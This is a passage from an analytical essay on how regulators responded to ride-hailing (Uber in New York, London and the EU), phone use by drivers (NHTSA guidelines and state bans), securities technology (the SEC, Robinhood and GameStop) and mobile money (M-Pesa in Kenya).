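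Koustas and colleagues mainly compared outcomes before and after the pay floor. A state congestion charge began the day after the pay floor, so they treat the results as the combined effect of all the policies. The averages also leave out people who wanted to drive but couldn't because Uber and Lyft stopped accepting new drivers in the city in April 2019. These people were probably worse off, but they do not appear in the trip records.

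Yellow cab drivers have benefited less from the city's efforts. They now take home between $40,000 and $58,000 a year before tax, and the taxi commission has raised their fare once in 14 years. The fixed fare, which once protected passengers from a monopoly, now stops drivers from charging more when their costs rise, while their competitors set their own fares.

### London and the European court

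Transport for London, the city's regulator, had more power over Uber than a fine would have given it, because Uber needed the regulator to renew its operating licence. In September 2017 Transport for London refused, criticising how Uber reported serious crimes and obtained drivers' background checks. Uber kept operating while it appealed, and changed its practices. In June 2018 a magistrate gave it a licence for 15 months instead of the usual five years. Transport for London refused again in November 2019, after finding that unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. In September 2020 a second magistrate granted Uber an 18-month licence.

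Both refusals appear to have worked as threats, even though Uber never stopped serving London. Short licences required Uber to show improvement every year or two, and the account-sharing came to light because the regulator kept looking. The licensing process did not cover drivers' pay. Drivers won the minimum wage and holiday pay through an employment case, which the UK Supreme Court decided in their favour in February 2021.

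On December 20, 2017, the European Court of Justice rejected the argument Uber had made in California, holding that Uber provided "a service in the field of transport". A taxi association in Barcelona had sued Uber over a service that used unlicensed drivers, and Uber had claimed the protection that EU law gives online services against national restrictions. The court reasoned that the drivers would not have had this work without the app, and that Uber had decisive influence over their conditions, including the maximum fare. California had made a similar point four years earlier about who controlled the payment. The ruling allowed each country to require licences but did not oblige it to, so the rules still differ widely across Europe.

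### Capture by taxi owners, and then by the apps

New York's medallion system fits Stigler's theory well, since medallion owners had the control over entry that he thought industries wanted most. Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test for capture. The cap on medallions began with a public purpose, but by 2014 about 90% of medallion taxi trips started in Manhattan, and people elsewhere in the city depended on cars that picked them up illegally. When the city and state created a new class of green taxis for those districts, medallion owners and others sued, which helped to delay the service. The lawsuit is good evidence of what the owners wanted, but it is harder to show that they, rather than the city's wish for auction income, kept the number of medallions so low in later years. This evidence supports weak capture at most. In Los Angeles, the order against the apps came one day before hundreds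 of cabs circled City Hall in protest, but the apps' drivers did lack city permits, so the timing proves little about capture.

California's decision doesn't look like regulatory capture by the ride-hailing companies. Taxi companies, cities and insurers all took part in the rulemaking, and the commission rejected Uber's main legal argument. Uber still said it was pleased with the draft, presumably because one state permit replaced negotiations with every city.

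The companies then sought the same result elsewhere through preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides local rules. The National League of Cities, which advocates for cities, counted 41 states that had preempted local regulation of ride-hailing by 2018. Austin, for example, required drivers to pass fingerprint background checks. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a May 2016 referendum to replace that rule, lost by 56% to 44%, and left. A year later the Texas legislature overrode the city with a statewide law that did not require fingerprints, and both companies came back. California cities have had similarly little say over driverless taxis, which the state also licenses.

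The case for state rules was reasonable, since a single trip may cross several city boundaries and a driver can't be expected to hold a permit from each city. That supports a common standard for insurance and background checks, but it doesn't justify taking away a city's control over how many cars use its streets, because congestion differs between cities.

The best record of the companies' intentions is the Uber Files, more than 124,000 internal documents from 2013 to 2017. Mark MacGann, formerly Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe, leaked them, and the Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published them in July 2022. They show that Uber had undisclosed contacts with ministers, including Emmanuel Macron when he was France's economy minister; proposed spending $90 million on lobbying and public relations in 2016; and used a "kill switch" to cut off access to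 company data during police raids. Uber replied that it would not make excuses for past behaviour and had changed under new management.

The documents mostly concern countries outside the United States, and several of those resisted. France forced Uber to suspend its service with unlicensed drivers in 2015, and the European Court of Justice ruled against the company two years later. The documents are therefore better evidence of what Uber intended than of what it achieved. Uber clearly succeeded in the American states, where the evidence of its intent is mostly public. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million supporting Proposition 22, a Californian ballot measure that exempted them from a state law treating most such workers as employees. It passed with 59% of the vote and guaranteed drivers minimum pay for time spent on trips, but not for time spent waiting.

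## Smartphones in the hands of drivers

Phone makers have a stronger case than Uber had for falling outside transport law. People mostly use their phones away from the road, and the makers' business doesn't depend on anyone reading messages while driving. But when a driver does, the harm occurs in traffic, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is responsible for the safety of vehicles and "motor vehicle equipment", and the states decide how people may drive. The FDA faced a similar question about medical apps and also left the makers of general-use phones alone.

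### Two seconds, twelve seconds

NHTSA began with the screens that carmakers build into dashboards. Its April 2013 guidelines were voluntary and covered only equipment installed at the factory. Under them, a task such as choosing a song is acceptable if the driver's glances away from the road average no more than 2 seconds each and add up to no more than 12 seconds. At 55 miles an hour, a car travels about 160 feet in 2 seconds and nearly 1,000 feet in 12.

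The 2-second limit comes from research linking longer glances to crashes and near misses. The 12-second limit has a weaker basis. NHTSA used tuning a car radio by hand as its benchmark and found that 85% of drivers looked away from the road for 12 seconds or less in total while doing it. A task that meets the limit is about as distracting as tuning a radio, but not necessarily safe. Carmakers can test a task by tracking drivers' eyes or by giving them goggles that clear for only 1.5 seconds at a time. Regardless of the results, the guidelines advise carmakers to block some functions while the car is moving, including typing messages, reading web pages and watching videos unrelated to driving.

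Phones were a bigger problem than dashboards. In the same month, NHTSA published a study in which researchers filmed 204 drivers in their own cars for an average of 31 days and checked their phone records. Sending or receiving a text on a handheld phone took a driver's eyes off the road for 23 seconds on average, almost twice the limit for a dashboard task. While drivers were handling a phone, the odds of a crash, near miss or similar conflict were 1.7 to 2.9 times as high, depending on the comparison. Talking on a phone did not significantly change the odds.

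### The 2016 proposal

In December 2016, NHTSA (2016) proposed extending the dashboard guidelines to phones in two ways. The agency preferred pairing, in which the driver would use the phone's functions through the car's own screen and controls, and the phone's screen would lock except for emergencies. If the car could not pair or the driver did not pair the phone, the phone would have a "driver mode", with a simplified display that met the 2-second and 12-second limits and blocked the same functions as a dashboard.

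Ideally, driver mode would switch on automatically, but a phone moving at 55 miles an hour may belong to a passenger. Companies had shown NHTSA several ways to distinguish drivers from passengers, such as sensors in the seats or a quick puzzle that a driver could not solve while driving. The agency thought these methods still needed work, so it would accept a mode that drivers switched on themselves until better detection was available. It suggested that manufacturers could conform within 16 months of the final guidelines. It planned to test phones and publish the results, but manufacturers that ignored the guidelines would face no penalty.

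### The dispute over authority

NHTSA argued that two statutes allowed it to give this advice. The Highway Safety Act directs the transportation secretary to assist private industry in making roads safer, and the Vehicle Safety Act directs NHTSA to research new technologies that may affect vehicle safety. The agency described the guidelines as a way of publishing its research conclusions, as it had done for seat belt reminders. It also noted that Congress had passed a provision on vehicle safety guidelines in 2015, under which they are not binding, though the provision neither granted nor removed the power to issue them.

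In a footnote, NHTSA made the bolder claim that it could regulate phones and apps "to the extent these technologies function as 'motor vehicle equipment'", although it had no current plans to do so.

The Consumer Technology Association, which represents device makers, rejected NHTSA's driver distraction guidelines. In a statement carried in The Auto Channel's *NHTSA Guidelines Jeopardize Continued Market Driven Innovations to Enhance Driver* (2016), it argued that the agency's jurisdiction "begins and ends with motor vehicle equipment" and does not extend to the design of phone apps. *OOIDA says 'hands off' concerning NHTSA's driver distraction guidelines* (Finney, 2017) reports that a truckers' association made the same objection.

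NHTSA had the better argument about its power to give advice, since a statute that tells an agency to do research and help industry surely lets it publish recommendations. But the industry had reason to doubt that the advice would stay voluntary in practice. The law firm K&L Gates' note *NHTSA Pushes For Smartphones to Incorporate Automatic Pairing and Driver Mode* (2016) pointed out that companies might comply to avoid a bad published test result, or because ignoring the guidelines could count against them in a lawsuit or a recall. The footnote's claim to regulatory power is weaker. A navigation app sold for use in cars could plausibly count as vehicle equipment, but a messaging app that people use everywhere is much harder to classify that way.

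Established carmakers took the other side in this dispute. After a public meeting in 2014, seven of the eight groups that sent comments supported NHTSA's plan, and only the wireless industry's association opposed it. General Motors and the main carmakers' association urged the agency to finish quickly. The association favoured pairing phones with cars, which would send drivers back to its members' screens, and thought the only acceptable driver mode was switching the phone off. This was sound safety advice, but it would also have benefited the carmakers commercially. Meanwhile, the device makers had set up a group to write their own guidelines, but abandoned the idea over liability concerns and published a catalogue of safety products instead.

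A new administration took office six weeks after the proposal appeared and froze pending regulations. *DOT, OMB Should Carefully Review NHTSA Distracted Driving Guidelines, Says CTA* (Santa, 2017) quotes the association's February 2017 letter, which asked the administration to review the guidelines from scratch. NHTSA appears never to have finalised or formally withdrawn them. Its February notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Drive-Mode Design* (2026), still described the 2016 text as something the agency had "proposed". The device makers got the outcome they wanted, but the freeze covered the whole government, so their letter may have made no difference.

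In its 2026 notice, NHTSA credits the proposal with contributing to the spread of Apple CarPlay and Android Auto, which display a simplified version of the phone on the car's screen. That is doubtful, because NHTSA observed in the proposal that carmakers and phone companies were already working on pairing phones with cars.

### Bans on drivers

There was no federal rule for phones, so responsibility fell on the driver. New York banned handheld calls by drivers in 2001, six years before the first iPhone, and other states followed. According to *Distracted driving*, Reagan's research review for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 32 states now ban both handheld calls and texting for all drivers, and another 17 ban only texting. Montana bans neither. The states were very quick by the simplest measure, the number of years from mass use to a binding rule. But their early laws covered calls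 and texts, and smartphones soon gave drivers much more to look at.

The early bans on handheld calls led to large, lasting drops in those calls, but their effect on crashes was less clear. In insurance data, collision claims stayed level or rose after states introduced bans, and a 2014 review of 11 studies found mixed results. Several later studies found fewer fatal crashes in states with handheld bans, but Reagan notes that their methods had limitations and their estimates varied widely.

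Reagan and colleagues (2023) studied broader laws in Oregon, Washington and California, which had banned nearly all use of electronic devices while driving. They compared rates of rear-end crashes before and after the laws, because distraction often plays a part in such crashes and they would not have to rely on police to identify it. The rates fell significantly in Oregon and Washington but not in California.

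The wording of the laws may explain the difference. Oregon and Washington banned holding a device at all and specified that the ban applied at red lights. California banned "holding and using" one, so a driver could claim to have held a phone without using it. Its law also did not mention temporary stops. But penalties differed too, and three states are too few to isolate the effect of the wording.

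Arizona's results suggest that the wording of a phone ban does not alone determine whether it works. The state also banned holding a phone, and a study the institute reported in October 2025 found that drivers then had fewer handheld conversations but kept using their phones in other ways. This is disappointing because studies consistently link handling a phone to crashes, while the evidence that talking causes them is mixed. One likely reason for the difference is that police can easily see a phone at a driver's ear, but not one in a driver's lap.

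### What the counts show, and what they miss

NHTSA's observers record how drivers use their phones at a sample of junctions across the country. The table combines their results, from NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* (2026), with deaths in crashes where police recorded a distracted driver. The 2023 death figure comes from the National Safety Council's *Distracted Driving*.

| | 2015 | 2023 | 2024 |
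|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in distraction-affected crashes | 3,477 | 3,283 | 3,208 |
| Drivers holding a phone to the ear | 3.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Drivers manipulating a handheld device | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

Drivers have roughly replaced holding a phone to the ear with manipulating a device, which is worse. Among drivers who looked 16 to 24 years old, 8.7% were manipulating a device in 2024, the highest rate since NHTSA began collecting this figure in 2005. NHTSA's observers watch only drivers stopped at a sign or a light in daylight, so the survey may overstate phone use at speed if people wait for a red light before picking up their phones. The size of the increase from 2023 to 2024 is also uncertain, because the 2023 estimate had a wide margin of error.

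In states where police could stop a driver simply for using a handheld phone, 4.1% of drivers were manipulating a device in 2024, compared with 5.2% elsewhere. The margins of error overlap, and the states differ in other ways, so this is at best weak evidence that the bans reduce such use.

If twice as many drivers are handling their phones, it is surprising that recorded deaths fell by 8%. Part of the explanation may be better crash avoidance technology in cars, and part is probably that the death figures miss many cases. Police usually learn that a driver was on the phone only if the driver admits it, and many reports record only "distraction/inattention, details unknown". NHTSA cites an estimate that attributes 6% of all crashes to phones, whereas police reports for 2014 linked phones to about 1%. Reagan thinks there is no reliable estimate of how many crashes distraction causes.

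A crash in Wisconsin on May 12, 2023, shows how easily a crash report could miss a driver's phone use. A 17-year-old in a pickup truck hit the corner of a stopped school bus, then struck and killed a 13-year-old girl waiting to board. He first told police he had been looking at his radio or at a field. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and makes recommendations but not rules, found this account unlikely because the bus's amber lights had been flashing for about 15 seconds. The sheriff's office extracted data from his phone, which provided more detailed evidence than is available in most crashes. The data showed that he had sent a text 19 seconds before the bus stopped and had inserted a photo into another message 4 seconds before it stopped.

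The case also shows the limits of a ban, because Wisconsin already prohibited texting by all drivers and any phone use by holders of a probationary licence like his. Pairing could not have helped either, because the 2010 truck had no screen to display information from a phone. Of the measures NHTSA had proposed in 2016, only a driver mode on the phone could have helped.

### Optional driving modes

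Apple added such a mode, Do Not Disturb While Driving, in the autumn of 2017, less than a year after NHTSA's proposal. It can silence notifications while the car is moving, and Google has a similar feature for Android. Both are optional, and the people who most need such a mode may be the least likely to choose it. In a national survey of iPhone owners published in 2020, only about one in five had set Apple's feature to switch on automatically when they drove.

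In 2020 the NTSB asked nine phone and software companies to build a lock-out, on by default, that would disable distracting functions in a moving vehicle. The request followed a fatal crash in California in which the driver had probably been playing a game on his phone while his car partly drove itself. The NTSB's 2025 report on the Wisconsin crash describes the companies' responses. Apple replied in 2022 that its driving mode was not on by default because a phone cannot reliably tell whether its user is the driver or a passenger. Google pointed to its voluntary feature. Nokia had stopped making phones, and the other six, including Samsung, had not replied in five years.

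Apple's difficulty was real, and NHTSA had acknowledged the same problem in 2016, but it does not rule out turning the mode on by default. The NTSB said the mode should come on for everyone in a moving vehicle and passengers should opt out. This would inconvenience people on buses and trains, and a driver could still opt out by falsely claiming to be a passenger. But the driver would have to do so deliberately, whereas today a driver can avoid the mode by leaving a setting alone.

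### Whether a duty on design would have worked better

A design rule would have had a practical advantage over the bans because police have to catch drivers one at a time, while Apple and Google could change the default on most phones through a software update. This is Lessig's point about code, and it also applies to AI developers whose models other firms use in regulated services. The best rule would probably have been narrow, requiring a driving mode that is on by default, an easy way for passengers to turn it off, and reports on how often people override it. Regulators could have used the reports to see whether drivers were simply dismissing the mode. NHTSA would almost certainly have needed new legislation to impose such a rule.

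There were good reasons not to make the full 2016 text binding. Its 12-second limit was based on radio tuning, and voluntary limits had not ensured that carmakers designed good systems. In a 2018 study that Reagan cites, drivers were less distracted using CarPlay or Android Auto than using the built-in systems of five carmakers, which suggests the phone companies could design a simpler display when they wanted to. A strict rule might also have backfired. Consumer Reports (2026) warns that drivers who find a car's system too restrictive may pick up their phones instead, and that fixed time limits ignore how people break tasks into shorter steps in traffic.

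It is uncertain whether a default mode would have prevented many crashes. Few drivers used the optional mode, which suggests that a default would reach far more of them, but this doesn't show how they would behave with it on. NHTSA is only now planning to study how existing driving modes affect attention, with about 72 volunteers in the Phoenix area. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Distraction* (2026) describes a separate study that will test CarPlay and Android Auto against the 2013 guidelines. Consumer Reports has asked the agency to look beyond the limits in those guidelines and find out which features distract drivers and what drivers do when a system blocks those features.

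## Share trading on the web and on phones

NHTSA could regulate phone makers only by arguing that a phone was vehicle equipment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American share markets, seldom needs such an argument. Its main statutes, passed between 1933 and 1940, apply to firms that sell securities to the public or trade them for customers, whether in an office, by telephone or on a screen. The web therefore raised mostly practical questions for the SEC at first, and apps that encourage people to trade raised a harder question twenty years later.

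### Prospectuses on a website

A company that sells new shares must deliver to buyers a prospectus that describes the business and its risks. By 1995 hundreds of companies were putting such documents online, but it was unclear whether this counted as delivery. In February the SEC's staff answered a law firm's enquiry by saying that it could, under strict conditions. The SEC's *Use of Electronic Media for Delivery Purposes* (1995), published that October, relaxed those conditions and also covered annual reports and voting papers.

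The commission reasoned that none of its statutes required paper, so companies could use electronic documents if investors received "substantially equivalent information". It judged equivalence by comparison with postal delivery. A letter alerts people that something has arrived, so a company that put a prospectus on its website normally had to notify investors separately. A letter also gives people a document they can keep, so the company could not hide the prospectus behind confusing menus or remove it too soon. Companies also needed some reason to believe that the document had reached the investor, such as the investor's informed consent to electronic delivery or a record of the download.

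In one of the release's worked examples, an investor agrees to use a company's website, discovers that his online service does not include web access, and withdraws his consent. The company must then send him paper documents. Many investors would also have lacked web access, since in the surveys the SEC cited, only between 31% and nearly half of households owned a computer. The SEC identified what the post had done for investors and asked companies to do the same online, which is close to the approach that follows from Lessig's argument.

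Seven months later, the SEC's *Use of Electronic Media by Broker-Dealers, Transfer Agents, and Investment Advisers* (1996) extended the approach to brokers and financial advisers. It still required handwritten signatures on paper for penny stocks, the low-priced shares whose buyers Congress had given special protection in 1990.

Both releases were only guidance, but the duty to deliver the documents was already binding. Cortez would predict that the guidance would become the default, and it did. The SEC added to it in 2000 but did not propose a rule to replace it until July 16, 2026. The default was not weak, however, because investors generally kept receiving paper until they chose otherwise. The new rule would let firms send documents electronically to anyone who had given an email address or mobile number and had not opted out (Brady, Hardy and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes New E-Delivery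 Framework*). People who now receive paper would get two paper warnings, 180 and 30 days before the switch.

### Trading systems that worked like exchanges

The SEC had more difficulty with the legal meaning of "exchange". Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a stock exchange is a regulator as well as a marketplace, and must enforce rules against fraud and treat participants fairly. Computer systems that matched buyers with sellers did much of an exchange's work but had registered as brokers, so they did not have these duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Alternative Trading Systems* traces the first important system, Instinet, to the early 1970s. Only institutions and securities firms could use it.

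A price-fixing scandal that broke in 1994 showed how this could hurt small investors. Dealers on the Nasdaq market had stopped quoting prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC found that these dealers also traded on Instinet, where 85% of the prices they quoted were better than those they offered the public. Instinet did not publish its prices, so the public could not see the difference.

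In January 1997 the SEC began requiring dealers to make their best prices on such systems available to everyone. A related rule required dealers to display customers' orders that improved on their own prices, and within about a week two traders were abusing it. They placed small orders to move the displayed price, traded at the new price and then cancelled the small orders. They made only $662.50, but the SEC's rules evidently still needed work.

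The SEC started a broader consultation in May 1997, proposed a rule in April 1998, received 70 comment letters and adopted the final text that December. *Regulation of Exchanges and Alternative Trading Systems* (1998) redefined an exchange as any organisation that brings together the orders of multiple buyers and sellers and matches them under fixed rules. Most of the new trading systems met that definition, but the SEC let them remain brokers if they accepted duties that grew with their share of trading.

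| System's share of trading | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | Notify the SEC, report every quarter, keep records of trades, and not call itself an exchange |
| 5% or more of a security | Also display its best prices to the public through a registered market |
| 20% or more of a security | Also admit users by objective standards, and plan for surges in trading and system failures |

A startup could thus begin with little paperwork. The SEC acted quickly once it had decided to, finishing 19 months after the consultation. But that was about 25 years after Instinet launched, and the delay had harmed the public. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* recounts that in 1991 Congressman Ed Markey asked the SEC's chairman why the agency was responding piecemeal to the splitting of the market. By 1998 the systems handled more than a fifth of orders in Nasdaq shares.

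Much of that speed came from the SEC's unusually broad powers. In 1996 Congress had authorised it to exempt anyone from any part of the 1934 act and to attach conditions, which let it create a category between broker and exchange. The FDA abandoned Pre-Cert because it lacked a comparable power. The SEC also knew who ran the trading systems, because the operators had registered as brokers, whereas many payment apps later grew up outside banking supervision. The operators already had to keep records and file reports on their systems, so the SEC could base its thresholds on actual trading volumes.

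### Staff messages on private phones

Brokers must keep copies of their business communications for at least three years so that investigators can find out who said what. The 1996 release confirmed that the record-keeping rules still applied when firms went electronic, and noted brokers' concerns about the cost of storing so many messages. When bankers began arranging deals on WhatsApp, which launched in 2009, the rules already covered their messages.

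Enforcement took much longer. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm admitted that its staff had often discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal email between 2018 and 2020, and that it had kept none of these messages. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), this happened across the firm, even among the supervisors responsible for preventing it. The firm paid the SEC $125 million, and the bank and its affiliates paid the futures regulator, the CFTC (2021), another $75 million.

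The SEC then opened similar investigations across the industry. The SEC (2024) reported charges against more than 100 firms and over $2 billion in penalties since that first case, including more than $600 million in the 2024 fiscal year. Another 12 firms agreed to pay $63.1 million in January 2025, a week before the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, was due to leave, according to A&O Shearman's note on the settlements.

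The SEC was slow partly because the offence itself made evidence hard to find. Its investigators rely heavily on documents that firms hand over, and J.P. Morgan frequently did not search its employees' personal phones when it answered subpoenas. But the SEC already had a warning from the foreign exchange scandal of 2013, cited by Gensler himself, in which traders had used unofficial channels. The agency had eight years to check whether brokers' staff were doing the same, and could have examined a sample of phones long before the practice became normal.

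Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, came to doubt that the firms the agency was punishing had "an achievable path to compliance", as they wrote in a September 2024 dissent quoted in Milbank's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026). Peirce wanted the agency to work out a practical rule with the industry before fining anyone, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Texting Crackdown a 'Cash Cow' for the SEC* (2024). Under new leadership, the SEC (2026) counted 95 such actions and $2.3 billion in penalties, and noted that the cases had "identified no direct investor harm".

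Peirce has a point about method, since a breach this common suggests that a ban on private messaging was not working. The point about harm is weaker, because investigators would have used the missing messages to find harm, and J.P. Morgan admitted that some of those messages were permanently out of investigators' reach.

### An app that encourages trading

Robinhood opened its app to the public in 2015. It was a registered broker with the same duties as its older rivals, but it charged no commission. Much of its income came from trading firms that paid it for customers' orders, an arrangement called payment for order flow, so it earned more when customers traded more.

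Robinhood's app made trading easy and a little like a game. New customers received a free share after scratching off images that resembled a lottery ticket. In early 2020, Robinhood's customers traded 40 times as many shares as Charles Schwab's for each dollar in the average account, according to press figures cited in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2021). Half of Robinhood's customers had never invested before, so the difference may partly reflect who chose the app.

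Barber and colleagues used counts of how many Robinhood customers held each share between May 2018 and August 2020. Each day they selected the 0.5% of shares with the largest percentage increase in holders, which gave almost 5,000 "herding episodes". Over the next 20 trading days, these shares lost an average of 4.7% after adjustment for movements in the wider market. Larger increases in holders preceded larger losses, which averaged 1.8% when the number of holders rose by at least 10% in a day and 19.6% in the 45 cases where it rose by at least 750%.

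Inexperienced people might herd on any app, so the researchers looked for effects of the design itself. Robinhood's "Top Mover" list showed the 20 shares whose prices had changed most in either direction, whereas many other sites listed winners and losers separately and displayed the winners more prominently. Robinhood's customers bought heavily into both, while other small investors preferred the winners. The list also excluded companies worth less than $300 million. Among companies whose prices had moved by similar amounts, those just above that threshold attracted more new Robinhood holders than those just below it. Since little else separates the two groups, this is strong evidence that the list changed what people bought.

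Welch (2020) used the same data and found that Robinhood's customers as a group did no worse than standard benchmarks, and Barber and colleagues found no reliable difference either. The losses followed rushes into companies worth less than $1 billion, and they are not evidence that the typical customer lost money. The app was one influence among several, since 73% of the episodes coincided with unusually heavy buying among small investors in general. The data count holders, not purchases, so the total cost of the rushes to customers can't be calculated.

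### The penalties, and what they left out

In December 2020 Robinhood, which charged no commissions, paid $65 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled customers about payment for order flow and failed to get them the best prices. The SEC calculated that poor prices had cost these customers $34.1 million more than they saved in commissions.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokers' self-regulatory body, imposed a larger penalty on Robinhood in June 2021, with a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest. It found that Robinhood had suffered serious outages in March 2020, had let software approve unsuitable customers for options trading, and had displayed false account balances. A 20-year-old customer had killed himself in June 2020 after the app showed him an inaccurate negative balance of about $730,000.

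All these charges rested on old duties to tell the truth, seek good prices and supervise the business. None covered the Top Mover list. The nearest federal duty was Regulation Best Interest, in force since June 2020, which requires brokers to put retail customers' interests first when recommending a trade. Robinhood maintained that it made no recommendations and that customers chose for themselves. The rule applies when a broker gives advice, but an app can also influence customers through what it displays.

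The Massachusetts securities regulator went further and filed a complaint in December 2020 that directly targeted Robinhood's game-like features. Robinhood challenged the state's conduct rule for brokers, lost in the state's highest court in August 2023, and settled in January 2024 for $7.5 million.

### GameStop

Shares of GameStop, a struggling video game retailer, closed at about $17 on January 4, 2021, and about $348 on January 27. Members of a Reddit forum had urged one another to buy, partly to hurt hedge funds that had bet on a fall. The SEC's staff found that the number of individual accounts trading the shares in a day rose from about 10,000 to nearly 900,000 over the month. By February 19 the price was about $41, so people who had bought near the top and still held the shares had lost most of their money.

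On January 28 Robinhood stopped customers from buying GameStop and several other shares, though they could still sell. Robinhood said it did this because of a demand for a larger deposit. Trades then took two business days to settle, and brokers had to leave deposits with a clearing house in case they failed to pay in the meantime. Early that morning the clearing house had asked Robinhood for about $3 billion more, though it later reduced the demand. Many customers suspected that Robinhood was protecting the hedge funds, but a federal judge dismissed customers' claims of a conspiracy.

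The SEC used its usual powers to address the settlement problem, adopting a rule in February 2023 that shortened settlement to one business day starting in May 2024. This reduces the sums that brokers must deposit. In their report, SEC staff had also asked whether game-like features encourage people to trade more, which proved much harder to address with a rule.

### The predictive analytics proposal

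In July 2023 the SEC proposed, by three votes to two, a rule on conflicts of interest in the technology that brokers and advisers use with investors. Suppose a broker earns money from each trade, and its software identifies a notification that makes customers trade more. The broker would have had to check whether the software put the firm's interest ahead of the customers' and, if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it. The rule would have been binding, whereas bank regulators have dealt with AI models mainly through guidance.

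The SEC's proposal defined "covered technology" to include any algorithm, model or similar process that predicts, guides or directs investment behaviour. Critics pointed out that this could cover an ordinary spreadsheet an adviser used to recommend a mix of shares and bonds. Brokers also objected that the SEC was abandoning its long reliance on disclosure only three years after Regulation Best Interest took effect. They added that firms might drop useful tools to avoid the cost of testing them. Others doubted that the SEC had the authority. That doubt grew in June 2024, when a federal appeals court struck down separate rules on private funds and narrowly interpreted one of the provisions the proposal relied on.

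The best of these objections was that the proposal was too broad. The evidence of harm concerned apps for small investors, yet the proposal also covered advisers to large institutions. But existing law was not an adequate substitute, because Regulation Best Interest still applied only when a broker made a recommendation. The SEC withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, along with 13 others, and offered no replacement.

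### How far the industry got its way

The financial industry had opposed the analytics proposal and wanted it withdrawn, but it is less clear whether its lobbying caused the withdrawal. Peirce and Uyeda had voted against the proposal in 2023, and by June 2025 they were part of the commission's majority under a new chairman, Paul Atkins, who was undoing much of his predecessor's programme. The change of government explains the timing at least as well as regulatory capture does.

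Other evidence counts against the idea that the industry simply captured the SEC. The commission fined many of Wall Street's largest firms over their messages, and its early settlements had unanimous support, according to the law firm Proskauer. When firms asked in 2025 for the easier terms given to later offenders, the commission refused, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Denies Motions Challenging Settlement Terms for Off-Channel Communications* (2025), although Peirce dissented. The industry has been more successful on electronic delivery. SIFMA, its trade body, says in its *Statement on SEC Proposed Rule on E-delivery* (2026) that it had sought the new default for years. State regulators and labour unions have asked the SEC to reconsider, according to Law360's *SEC E-Delivery Plan Draws Access Concerns, Enviro Praise*, but environmental groups support the change, and most investors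 now have email.

On app design, the SEC could have replaced its proposal with a narrower rule for features that prompt small investors to trade. It could also have started by collecting evidence. Robinhood stopped publishing the figures behind the herding study in August 2020, but the 1934 act already lets the SEC require reports from brokers. The SEC could therefore get better data without first settling the argument over conflicts of interest.

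## Payment apps and accounts that looked like bank accounts

The SEC can require reports from Robinhood because Robinhood is a registered broker. In August 2006 the Central Bank of Kenya had no such power over Safaricom, a mobile phone company that wanted to let its customers send money by text message. Kenya had a banking law but no payments law. Only 19% of the population had a bank account, while more than half owned a phone or could borrow one.

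### M-Pesa in Kenya

Safaricom called the service M-Pesa, after the Swahili word for money. Suppose a worker in Nairobi wants to send 1,000 shillings to her mother in a village. She gives the cash to an M-Pesa agent, often a shopkeeper, who keeps it and transfers 1,000 electronic shillings from his M-Pesa balance to hers. She sends them to her mother's phone, and an agent in the village exchanges them for cash. Agents pay for their electronic balances in advance, and that money goes into a trust account at a commercial bank, where Safaricom cannot spend it. The trust account should therefore always hold one shilling for every electronic shilling.

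In January 2007 the central bank's lawyer concluded that M-Pesa was not a banking business. Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study produced with the central bank, sets out the reasoning. Under Kenya's Banking Act, a bank takes deposits from the public and uses the money at its own risk, for example by lending it. Safaricom would not lend its customers' money, use it to fund its business, or pay or receive interest on it. The central bank had a general mandate to promote sound payment systems, but nobody had tested whether this covered companies that were not banks. Its draft payments bill was a low priority for parliament.

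Safaricom wanted assurance before it launched M-Pesa, so in February 2007 the central bank's acting governor sent it a short "letter of no objection". The letter allowed the service to start provided Safaricom protected customers against fraud and loss, guarded against money laundering and kept records for regulators. Safaricom also had to send the central bank monthly figures, and it sought approval before adding services such as salary payments.

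M-Pesa opened in March 2007 and within two years had more than five million customers, more than all of Kenya's banks combined. The banks complained that Safaricom, which ran M-Pesa, was doing their work without their regulatory burden, and some wanted the central bank to freeze the service. They had a fair point about agents, which Safaricom could use but banks could not. In December 2008 the acting finance minister, John Michuki, ordered an audit, saying, "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well."

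The central bank defended its decision with useful evidence, but not all of it was independent. The consultancy that tested M-Pesa's software had also developed it. A survey of more than 3,000 users found that over 80% were happy with the service and 21% used it to store money. The lawyer had reasoned that M-Pesa did not take deposits, but the customers who stored money there were treating it as a savings account. The trust protected their money if Safaricom failed, but not if the bank holding it did.

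Kenya's Parliament passed the National Payment System Act in 2011, four years after the launch. The detailed rules, *The National Payment System Regulations, 2014* (2014), made the trust arrangement binding. Cortez would have expected the 2007 letter to become a lasting but weak default, but the central bank had been strict about keeping customers' money safe, which mattered most, and the later law kept that condition.

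### Whether M-Pesa reduced poverty

The best-known evidence comes from *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016). Suri and Jack surveyed 3,000 households in 2008 and followed them until 2014. They counted the M-Pesa agents within a kilometre of each home and compared households that gained many agents between 2008 and 2010 with households in the same area that gained few. They chose this over comparing users with non-users because people who adopt a new service may already be better off. Their earlier tests had suggested that the spread of agents in those years was unrelated to how well households had been doing.

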